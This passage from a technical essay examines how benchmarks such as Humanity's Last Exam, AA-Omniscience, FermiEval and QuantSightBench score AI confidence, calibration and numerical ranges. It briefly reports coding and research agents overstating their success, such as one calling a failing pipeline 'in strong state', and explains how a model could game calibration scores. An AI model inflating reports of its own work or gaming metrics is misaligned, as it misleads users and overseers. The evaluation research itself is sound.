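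OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol whatever the penalty for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose by four points. The share of all questions answered wrong therefore fell by more than 44%.

### When a right answer lowers the score

Artificial Analysis also combines AA-Omniscience with eight other evaluations in its Intelligence Index, a general measure of how capable models are. Instead of the Net Score, the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October uses accuracy, with a weight of 10%, and the "non-hallucination" rate (1 minus the hallucination rate), with a weight of 5%.

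Adding the two parts separately can lower a model's score when it answers one more question correctly. A model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions per hundred questions, close to Claude Fable 5.1's record, contributes 10 × 0.68 = 6.80 points for accuracy and 5 × (1 − 22/32) = 1.56 for non-hallucination, or 8.36 in total. If it replaces one abstention with a right answer, the accuracy part rises to 6.90. But the non-hallucination part falls to 5 × (1 − 22/31) = 1.45, because the same 22 errors are now a larger share of the 31 questions it didn't get right. The total drops to 8.35.

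The loss is tiny, but it means this model would do better to abstain on that question even if it were certain of the answer. The effective penalty in this sum also varies between models, because the value of each answer depends on how many other questions the model got right and wrong. Giving the Net Score the full 15% weight would avoid both problems, since every right answer would raise the total by a fixed amount and every wrong answer would lower it by the same amount.

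## Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

On AA-Omniscience, a model can express doubt only by abstaining or hedging, and neither earns any points. The prompt for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, tells the model to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. A second language model, o3-mini, then compares the answer with the reference and extracts the confidence score. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe this procedure in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

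If a response contains no confidence score, o3-mini records 100%. A bare "I don't know" therefore counts as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence, but adding "0%" would make it count as perfectly calibrated. The prompt doesn't include this rule or an explanation of how the evaluators will use the number.

The evaluators report accuracy and calibration error. To calculate calibration error, they group answers by stated confidence, square the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, average the squares and take the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more than they would in a plain average. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard describes calibration error as an important metric but ranks models by accuracy alone, so stating 99% confidence on every question does not lower a model's rank.

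The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) presents a separate Risk Index in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* that averages six tests of high-risk behaviour, one of which is miscalibration on HLE.

### Results since 2025

The first models tested on HLE got fewer than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors between 73 and 89 percentage points. The next table compares some of them with later models. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale's figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as of May 2026, and the last two rows come from the leaderboard in late November. The final column shows the calibration error a model with the same accuracy would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

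| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Second place, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| First place, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

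Calibration error fell by 50 points between GPT-4o and the model in first place. The same gain in accuracy would have reduced the error of an always-certain model by 52 points, so higher accuracy alone could account for the whole improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was only slightly better calibrated than an always-certain model. The model in second place had almost the same accuracy and less than half the calibration error, which shows that a model can be much better calibrated without answering more questions correctly.

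For the newest models, accuracy is often the only figure available. The leaderboard lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 46.1% with no calibration error. In September 2026 the developers launched HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question subset, and an October overview from Scale Labs showed its top three scores (60.6%, 55.0% and 53.2%) without calibration errors. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% on this subset and GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%. A model that always claims certainty and is right 80% of the time has a calibration error of 20 percentage points, so future calibration errors will look small even if models never express doubt.

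The way the developers chose the questions exaggerates the early errors. They accepted a short-answer question only if every model they tried got it wrong, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. As with SimpleQA, this can make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Later models weren't used to select the questions, so their errors are better evidence of overclaiming.

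Faulty reference answers also add to the error. In an audit of 200 questions, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. If all of those answers were wrong, a model that gave every true answer with 100% confidence would have a calibration error of about 15.

### Coding agents that expect to succeed

Agents, which work through a task in many steps, can overstate their success on a whole task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that usually span several files. For each attempt, another agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success, once before the work began and once after reading the finished code. In a third condition, the researchers told it to look for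 bugs before estimating.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after reading the code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC after reading the code | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Brier score after reading the code | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
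| Brier score after looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score of always stating the share solved | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

All of the agents' Brier scores are worse than 0.25, the score for answering "50%" every time. The agents could read files but not run tests, so their job was harder than that of a programmer reviewing the same code. The AUROC figures are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks, and none of the three in the table is distinguishable from chance.

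Looking for bugs sometimes helped a great deal. In one task, an ordinary reviewer gave a failed one-line fix an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another function would still leave out the new field. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction lowered estimates by nearly the same amount on successes (11 points) and failures (12 points), so the agent became less optimistic but no better at telling them apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more on failures, but the differences were not statistically significant.

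Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, studied how such estimates affect decisions. They first asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. All the models overestimated their success, although most could distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they would fail better than chance. The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for solving the task and lost $1 for failing, the same penalty as on AA-Omniscience. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, and a model that accepted every contract would break even on average.

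The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high, which made the choices worse. After several contracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptance rate to about half and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many and made almost nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become more cautious about all the tasks, without getting better at recognizing which ones it could solve.

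The two teams found different trends in confidence during long tasks. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for an estimate after every step of software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence usually fell. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it dropped about as much on successes as on failures. The results may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate observer. Seeing more of the work did not reliably make the estimates more informative in either experiment.

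Other researchers found the same optimism in agents' ordinary reports. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research tasks, describes one that called its pipeline "in strong state" when its average return was about 17, against 3,395 for the baseline. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent working in business software almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right. The paper suggests that training gives coding agents clear signals about whether code runs but few about whether it achieves the business goal, so they learn to treat code that runs as proof that the goal was met. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because it did not vary the training.

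These results come from models that failed most of their tasks. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5 was solving 99.4% of the tasks in a revised SWE-bench Pro, according to Scale Labs. An agent with that record could predict success every time and be almost perfectly calibrated, even if it could not recognize any of its failures.

### What calibration error leaves out

A developer could cut the leading model's calibration error on HLE from 39 to nearly zero by having it state 55% confidence on every question. A user would then learn nothing about which answers to check. The Brier score would be about 0.248, barely better than the 0.25 for always stating 50%. If CAIS's Risk Index uses the same calibration error, this would also make the model look safer.

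Recalibration can unintentionally do nearly the same thing. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success, to the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex gave after reading the code. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the order of the estimates didn't change, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. A programmer using the recalibrated estimates to decide which patches to review would have learned little beyond the average success rate.

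A model that gets every question wrong and always states 0% confidence has zero calibration error and, as noted in the first section, a perfect Brier score. Switching to the Brier score therefore fixes the problem of the constant 55% but not this one. A model could even improve either score by answering a difficult question with deliberate nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Publishing accuracy beside the calibration error reveals the nonsense answers but not the constant 55%.

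The HLE figures contain part of a proper score. The square of the calibration error is approximately REL, the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition, and UNC follows from the accuracy. The figures don't include RES, which measures how far accuracy differs between answers given with different levels of confidence. For the two models with accuracies near 46.5%, REL is about 0.04 and 0.26, while UNC is 0.25 for both. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which has the higher REL, could have the better Brier score only if its RES were at least 0.22 higher, and RES can't exceed 0.25. The model with the lower calibration error therefore almost certainly has the better Brier score. For two models with calibration errors of 38 and 39, the published figures aren't enough to determine which has the better Brier score.

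### Is the shortage in discrimination?

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that better calibration would not be enough to eliminate hallucinations. They say models have become more factual mainly by storing more facts, and have improved much less at detecting which facts they lack. To remove errors by abstaining, a model must identify which particular answers are wrong, and it can't do that just by having confidence that is accurate on average.

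They illustrate the loss of right answers with simulated data for a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong, has well-calibrated confidence, and has an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the errors to 5% means discarding 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss would still be about 28%, and it falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC for realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

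If the 5% is a share of all questions, the simulated model starts with 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones per thousand. After filtering, it gives 360 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and withholds the other 590. The filter prevents 200 errors but loses 390 right answers, which is worthwhile only for someone who loses at least about twice as much from an error as they gain from a right answer. The 52% figure therefore reflects a strict target, and a user with a lower penalty for errors would choose a looser one.

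Some real systems do better than the simulation. In the SimpleQA experiment, having GPT-5 answer twice and abstain when its answers disagreed cut its errors from 44% to 14% of all questions and lost only a seventh of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.71 and confidence scores that follow bell curves, an equal cut in errors would lose nearly two-fifths of the right answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's low error rate on AA-Omniscience, which came after the paper, also looks encouraging, but it doesn't show how many right answers the model lost by abstaining.

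Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may fundamentally lack the information needed to separate truths from errors. They note that probes, which try to read truthfulness from a model's internal activity, often fail on new kinds of question. They also cite work in which training taught models to admit deliberate violations of safety rules but not to admit hallucinations. Both findings fit the conjecture, but they would also fit if developers had never rewarded models enough for telling truths from errors. Most of the AUROC figures come from models not trained specifically to do this. The evidence is stronger that the tested models discriminate poorly than that models cannot do better.

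### Wording that matches internal uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose defining hallucination as a confident error instead of any error. An unsure model could then give its best answer with a hedge, which keeps the information that abstaining would throw away. The hedge has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects the model's uncertainty about that particular answer. Under their definition, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one.

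Requiring a model's stated confidence to match the consistency of its answers would fill a gap in the benchmarks discussed so far, which give no credit for hedged answers such as "I'd guess 1987". A model couldn't meet this requirement by always stating 55% confidence, because that would be too low whenever its answers were stable. An evaluator can check the match without an answer key by asking the same question many times.

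That last advantage is also the main weakness. Suppose that on some questions a model gives the same answer 95 times out of 100, but the answer is right only 60% of the time. A faithful model would state about 95% confidence. Its expected Brier score would be 0.36, worse than the 0.24 it would get by stating 60%. A proper score rewards the model for stating how often it is right, not how often it repeats itself, so it agrees with faithfulness only when repetition is a good guide to truth. Repetition is useful evidence, as Wei and colleagues found, but a misconception that appears throughout the training text could produce the same wrong answer every time.

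Yona and colleagues accept this. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can remove them. But for a user, an honest mistake is as misleading as any other confident falsehood. Scoring faithfulness alone would also reward a model for becoming more repetitive, because a model that never varies its answers can sound confident about all of them and still count as faithful.

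Whether hedging is better than abstaining depends on whether users check hedged answers before relying on them. In the simulation, the model could hedge the 390 right answers it would otherwise discard, but it would also keep the 200 wrong ones. Users gain if they check these answers, but if they ignore the hedges, they still get the original 250 errors per thousand questions.

### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

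Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) start from this user's decision in *ECUASn*. The name stands for expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems, and the subscript n indexes a family of scores. They object to the usual practice of reporting accuracy for the answers and a separate metric for the confidence, because neither number measures how well users will do if they use the confidence to accept or reject answers.

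Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs 1, accepting a right one costs nothing, and rejecting any answer costs γ, perhaps because a person must then look it up. If the model states confidence q, its uncertainty is u = 1 − q, and the user should accept the answer when u is at most γ. An evaluator rarely knows γ, so ECUAS averages the cost over all its values, giving each the weight (n + 1)γⁿ⁻¹. For a question with an unlimited number of possible answers and n above 0, the cost is

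uⁿ⁺¹ if the answer is right, and

uⁿ⁺¹ + ((n + 1)/n)(1 − uⁿ) if it is wrong.

The first term comes from the values of γ at which the user rejects the answer, and the second comes from the values at which the user accepts a wrong answer. When n = 0, the loss is u for a right answer and u − ln u for a wrong one. The formula changes slightly for multiple-choice questions, because the most likely of K options must have a probability of at least 1/K.

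When n = 1, a right answer has a loss of (1 − q)² and a wrong one has a loss of 1 + q², so the average loss is the error rate plus the Brier score. This average also equals the score from the SimpleQA section that averages over every abstention threshold, after that score is converted to a loss and doubled. The section on right-or-wrong training rewards covers a reward built from the same two parts.

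All members of the family that have a finite n are strictly proper for the stated confidence and also reward right answers. The next table compares calibration error with two of them. Models A, B and C are the hypothetical models from the first section, and D and E are new.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | ECUAS, n = 1 | ECUAS, n = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always states 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
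| B: states 90% or 50%, correctly | 70% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| C: like B, but states 100% or 80% | 70% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.52 | infinite |
| D: always states 95% | 80% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| E: always wrong, states 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A, B and E tie for the best calibration error. ECUAS separates them and gives E a loss of 1, the same as if a user rejected every answer. It also distinguishes B from C. The older AURC metric, the area under a curve of error rate against the share of answers accepted, can't distinguish them because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Estienne and colleagues consider ignoring the scores' actual values a major flaw, since users need to be able to read a stated probability as a probability.

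The ranking of the models depends on n. Model D overclaims on every question but gets more of them right, and it has the lowest cost when n = 1. When n = 0, the score gives more weight to users who would rather reject an answer than risk an error, and Model B has a lower cost than D. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. As n grows, confidence matters less, and the score approaches the plain error rate.

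For the coding agents, ECUAS is more practical than calibration error because it shows whether the estimates are worth using. With n = 1, ECUAS is the failure rate plus the published Brier score. Estimates made after reading the code give 1.05 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 1.09 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.43 for Gemini 3 Pro. All three are above 1, so averaged over the possible penalties for rejection, users would have done better to reject every patch than to take the estimates at face value. Looking for bugs reduced the values to 0.96, 0.99 and 1.29, which made using the first two models' estimates slightly better than rejecting every patch.

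The same calculation could reverse the top two places on the HLE leaderboard. Without the missing RES term, the loss with n = 1 is about 0.85 for the first-place model and 0.82 for the second-place model. If their confidence separates right from wrong answers equally well, the second-place model is the better choice for users who rely on stated confidence, even though its accuracy is eight percentage points lower.

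A combined score still doesn't show which of its two parts has changed, so a rise in accuracy can hide growing overconfidence, as in Model D. It also requires the model's confidence in the meaning of an answer. If a model divides its probability among several phrasings of the same fact, the probability of any one phrasing understates its confidence, and Estienne and colleagues show that the right measure adds up the probabilities of all phrasings with the same meaning. With n = 0, a single wrong answer stated at 100% makes the average infinite. To use that version on HLE, evaluators would first have to drop the rule that records a missing confidence score as 100%.

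## Numerical ranges scored by whether they contain the answer

In Humanity's Last Exam, a model gives an answer and then its confidence. When the answer is a number, an evaluator can instead fix the confidence and ask for a matching range. A 90% range should contain the true value nine times out of ten. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes a case where GPT-5.1 was asked to forecast Montreal's population in 2027 and added, unprompted, a plausible range of 4.52 to 4.96 million. It attached no percentage, so nobody can check whether the range was wide enough.

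Evaluators usually score numerical ranges by coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value. The model chooses the width of each range, whereas the evaluator sets the width under a tolerance score.

### Reaching 90% without knowing anything

If each range that contains the answer scores one point, an honest 90% range scores 0.9 points on average and an unlimited range always scores 1. Coverage used this way is improper because a dishonest range can score higher on average than an honest one. *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls it "very intuitive, but not a proper score".

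The evaluator could instead reward coverage for being close to 90%, so that 100% counts as a failure. A model can then get exactly 90% by giving an unlimited range on nine questions out of ten and an empty range on the tenth. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version that chooses between the two at random, and calls the result completely uninformative. Banning infinite and empty ranges wouldn't help much, because on most questions "zero to a trillion trillion" would contain the answer and "exactly 1" would miss it.

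Asking for the shortest range with 90% coverage does not fix the problem, because Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, for the kinds of belief that matter in practice, no score makes that range the best report. Nor does any score single out the set of all ranges with a 90% chance of containing the answer. A score can elicit the equal-tailed range, which runs from the forecaster's 5% quantile to their 95% quantile, leaving a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

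### The Winkler interval score

The standard score for such a range dates from a 1972 article by Robert Winkler. If the requested level is 1 − α and the range runs from l to u, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the true value falls outside the range).

Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20. A range of width 10 scores 10 if it contains the true value, and 10 + 20 × 1 = 30 if it misses by 1. *FinBench* (2026) applies the score to 80% ranges for financial returns and calls the two faults the score penalizes "cowardice" (wide ranges) and "recklessness" (tight ranges that miss).

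Take a forecaster who thinks every value between 0 and 100 is equally likely:

| Range reported | Chance of containing the answer | Expected interval score at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 75 | 50% | 175 |
| 10 to 90 | 80% | 100 |
| 5 to 95 | 90% | 95 |
| 0 to 90 | 90% | 100 |
| 0 to 100 | 100% | 100 |

The best report is 5 to 95, the forecaster's true 5% and 95% quantiles. Suppose the forecaster raises the lower end by a small amount d. The narrower range always reduces the penalty for width by d, but if the true value lies below the range, the penalty for missing grows by 20d. Raising the lower end therefore reduces the expected penalty as long as the chance of a value below it is less than 1 in 20, so the best lower end is the 5% quantile. By the same argument, the best upper end is the 95% quantile.

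Reporting the two quantiles is also the best strategy under other scores. Brehmer and Gneiting show that Winkler's score is essentially the only one of these that treats both ends of the range alike and doesn't change when every number shifts by the same amount. Large forecasting competitions and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub have used versions of it.

As with single-number estimates, the prompt has to ask for what the score rewards. If a forecaster thinks a delay is most likely close to zero, the shortest 90% range starts at zero, while the equal-tailed range starts a little higher. A forecaster who honestly gives the shortest range therefore loses points. The prompts in the next two benchmarks ask for an interval at a given level without naming the quantiles or the score.

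### FermiEval: the same coverage at every level

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, built FermiEval from Science Olympiad questions that call for rough estimates, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The answer key gives only a power of ten, and the model replies with two whole-number exponents. The team used 500 questions to work out corrections and another 500 for testing. The main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model, all small and inexpensive.

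The team requested ranges at 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%. On average, the 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Coverage stayed roughly flat as the requested level rose. For example, GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Rounding to whole exponents can't explain the shortfall, because whole-number answers can push a perfect forecaster's coverage above the requested level but not below it, as Brehmer and Gneiting point out.

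Epstein and colleagues suggest that each time a model answers, it uses only a random slice of its own probability distribution as if it were the whole. If the slice holds a share β of the probability, a range requested at level 1 − α has coverage β(1 − α). With β at 0.65, this gives 59%, 62% and 64% at the first three levels, close to GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage. A model that ignored the requested percentage would also have nearly flat coverage, so the coverage figures alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

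The team then corrected the ranges with conformal adjustment, which uses past errors to decide how much to widen new ranges. For each of the 500 set-aside questions, they measured how far the answer fell outside the stated range, counting the distance as negative if the answer was inside. They sorted these distances and, for a 90% target, took the 451st smallest. They then widened every new range by that amount at both ends. If the new questions resemble the old ones, at least 90% of the widened ranges should contain the answer.

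Coverage moved close to the requested level for all three models. The average interval score fell by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. The next table gives the figures for GPT-4o-mini, along with results for a second correction that builds the range from the probability the model assigns to each whole number as the first token of its answer.

| Requested level | Coverage, stated ranges | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated ranges | Score, conformal | Score, token probabilities |
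|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 20.8 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 42.7 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 109.0 | 191.0 |

At the 90% level, using token probabilities raised coverage from 63% to 85% but made the interval score worse, because the added penalty for wider ranges exceeded the reduction in penalties for misses. An evaluator who looked only at coverage would have adopted this correction.

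Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the multiplier on a miss rises from 20 to 200. Scores in the last row can be compared with the score of a range that covers every possible answer. The team kept only questions with answers between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰, so such a range is 200 powers of ten wide and always scores 200. The stated 99% ranges of all three models scored worse than that. After conformal adjustment, they scored between 109 and 125.

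### What conformal adjustment can't do

FermiEval's adjustment widens every range by the same amount, so it adds no information about which questions the model is least sure of. Similarly, recalibrating the coding agents made their estimates accurate on average but no better at identifying failures.

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. A model could cover 99% of the answers in economics and 70% of those in medicine and still meet an overall target. With a few known groups and enough past examples in each, the evaluator can adjust each group separately. But *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that when questions vary continuously, any method that guarantees 90% coverage for each individual question, whatever the data look like, must return ranges as uninformative as the strategy of mixing unlimited and empty ones.

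In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) show how much stronger models' ranges need to be widened. They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 95% ranges on 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Coverage was between 9% and 44%. Conformal adjustment brought it near 95% in most cases by making the ranges much wider. The paper reports an expansion of two to five times, but its formula applies that multiplier on each side of the estimate, so the new ranges are four to ten times as wide as the old ones.

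Hobor and colleagues advise collecting at least 15 past examples for each model and subject. A 95% guarantee strictly needs 19, because with fewer examples the rule requires an error larger than any in the sample, so only an unlimited range meets the guarantee. Likewise, a 99% guarantee needs 99 examples.

### QuantSightBench: forecasts from the news

Qin and Andriushchenko tested ranges on future events. They used an automated pipeline to turn news articles into 1,000 questions that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, and to filter out those a model could answer by calculation or recall. One question was the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025 (117.6 million ounces). All the models had a documented knowledge cutoff before September 2025, and in the main test they could search about 320,000 news articles. The filter let through at least one question about something already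 settled, a climate finance commitment that countries had agreed in November 2024. Questions like that should make coverage look better than it would on true forecasts.

None of the 11 models reached 90%. These are the figures for eight of them:

| Model, with search | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
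| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

With 1,000 questions, chance alone could move each figure by nearly three points either way. That makes the order of the middle models uncertain, but it is too small to explain the shortfall, since even Gemini 3.1 Pro missed twice as often as a 90% range should.

Qin and Andriushchenko tested three models at 80%, 90% and 95% confidence. Unlike the models in FermiEval, these widened their ranges as the level rose, though never by enough. When the prompt asked for a range without naming a level, coverage fell to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. A single conformal adjustment for all questions would therefore tend to make ranges too wide for small numbers and leave them too narrow for large ones.

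Search generally improved both coverage and the interval score, most for open-weight models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. Across all models, coverage was about 86% when a model stopped after one round of searching and 65% when it took five. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to difficulty, since models search longer when the answer is harder to find. In a small test by Hobor and colleagues, by contrast, web search raised the median error of Gemini 3 Pro by 77% and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140%. The statistics in that test came from raw survey data and didn't appear verbatim in any published source, so the models may have found similar figures for the wrong group.

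The effect of longer reasoning also differed. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but did not improve GPT-5.1's. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit.

### Why the scores use logarithms

The interval score is in the same units as the answer. If one question is about a percentage and another about a population, a small relative error on the second can outweigh any error on the first. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take the logarithm of both ends of the range and of the true value before scoring. A range that misses the true value by a factor of two then gets the same penalty at any scale, which for a 90% range is 20 × ln 2, or about 14. FermiEval gets the same effect by scoring exponents.

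Taking logarithms doesn't change the best report. The logarithm preserves order, so the 5% quantile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 5% quantile. But taking logarithms changes how much each miss counts, so it can change the ranking of models. It also rules out negative answers, and a range that starts at zero has infinite width.

Claude Opus 4.6 (7.00) did slightly better than GPT-5.4 (7.32) on this log score, although its coverage was lower. GPT-5.1 also beat GPT-5.4 on it despite slightly lower coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide ranges that still missed often.

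### Scoring a whole distribution

A range gives two points of a forecaster's belief and leaves out the rest. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers all of it. Let F(x) be the stated probability that the answer is at most x. For a true value y, the score is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each x, the term being integrated is the Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast of whether the answer is at most x. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every possible x. Lower is better, and the forecaster's true distribution is the only best report as long as its mean is finite.

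Suppose a forecaster thinks the answer is equally likely to be 10 or 20. Between those values, F is 0.5 and the indicator is either 0 or 1, so the honest report receives a CRPS penalty of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 whichever answer is right. Claiming certainty in 10 gives a penalty of 0 half the time and 10 the other half, for an average of 5. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error, which lets an evaluator compare models that state their uncertainty with models that don't.

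*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) used the CRPS to score models' estimates of 178 statistics about jobs, company finance and health, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes whose blood mercury is within a given range. Each model chose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and stated its parameters. The team divided each model's score by that of a simple statistical estimate based on five randomly drawn records, so a ratio below 1 means the model did better than that estimate.

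| Model | Jobs | Health | Company finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.42 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| o3-mini | 3.17 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 1.86 | 1.10 |

Only one of these nine ratios is below 1, and only slightly. The CRPS, which Renda and colleagues present as their measure of calibration, also reflects how informative the forecast is, as the Brier score does. The ratios are worst for jobs, where the team found the models' stated uncertainty fairly reasonable but their central estimates poor. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model overclaims also has to check coverage.

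### What each score asks for

| Score | The model gives | The evaluator chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any range | The level |
| Winkler interval score | Two named quantiles | The level and the scale |
| CRPS | A full distribution | The scale and a format for the distribution |

A full distribution gives the evaluator the most information but also gives the model more ways to fail for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. The OpenEstimate prompt has to explain that the parameters of a lognormal distribution are logarithms. A model that means 30 dollars and writes 30 has stated a median of about ten trillion dollars. Llama 3 8B, a small model, misread the units and had a health ratio of 19. Asking for several quantiles avoids such mistakes, and the evaluator can average the interval scores of the matching pairs. Averaging over every level, with each score weighted by α/2, gives exactly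 the CRPS.

Coverage is still useful for diagnosis because it shows directly when "90%" ranges contain the answer only 75% of the time. It is dangerous as a target, especially in training, where a model could learn to give an unlimited range. Qin and Andriushchenko propose their log interval score as a training reward instead.

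## Training on right-or-wrong rewards, with and without a Brier term

The SimpleQA experiment did not train any models. With reinforcement learning, researchers can test more directly whether a score shapes behaviour by training copies of one model on different rewards and comparing how they behave.

Training on questions with known answers usually uses a binary reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples several responses to each question from the model and makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average. When one guess in eight happens to be right, training reinforces that guess. An abstention gets 0, which is never above the average, so training never reinforces it.

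*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of training with a binary reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, using Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. Before training, the model got 23.0% right and 44.5% wrong, and it abstained on the remaining 32.5% when told that it could. After training, it never abstained, and it got 37.0% right and 63.0% wrong. Abstentions also vanished on three datasets not used in training. On Natural Questions, right answers rose by 14 percentage points and wrong answers by 18.5, so if a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, the trained model scores worse whenever an error loses more than about 0.76 points.

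A binary reward also gives a model no reason to state its confidence honestly, because the number has no effect on the reward.

### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyses what could be wrong with it and states a confidence q. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

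R = y − (q − y)².

At confidence q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². At 100% confidence, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns −1. At 0% confidence, both earn 0.

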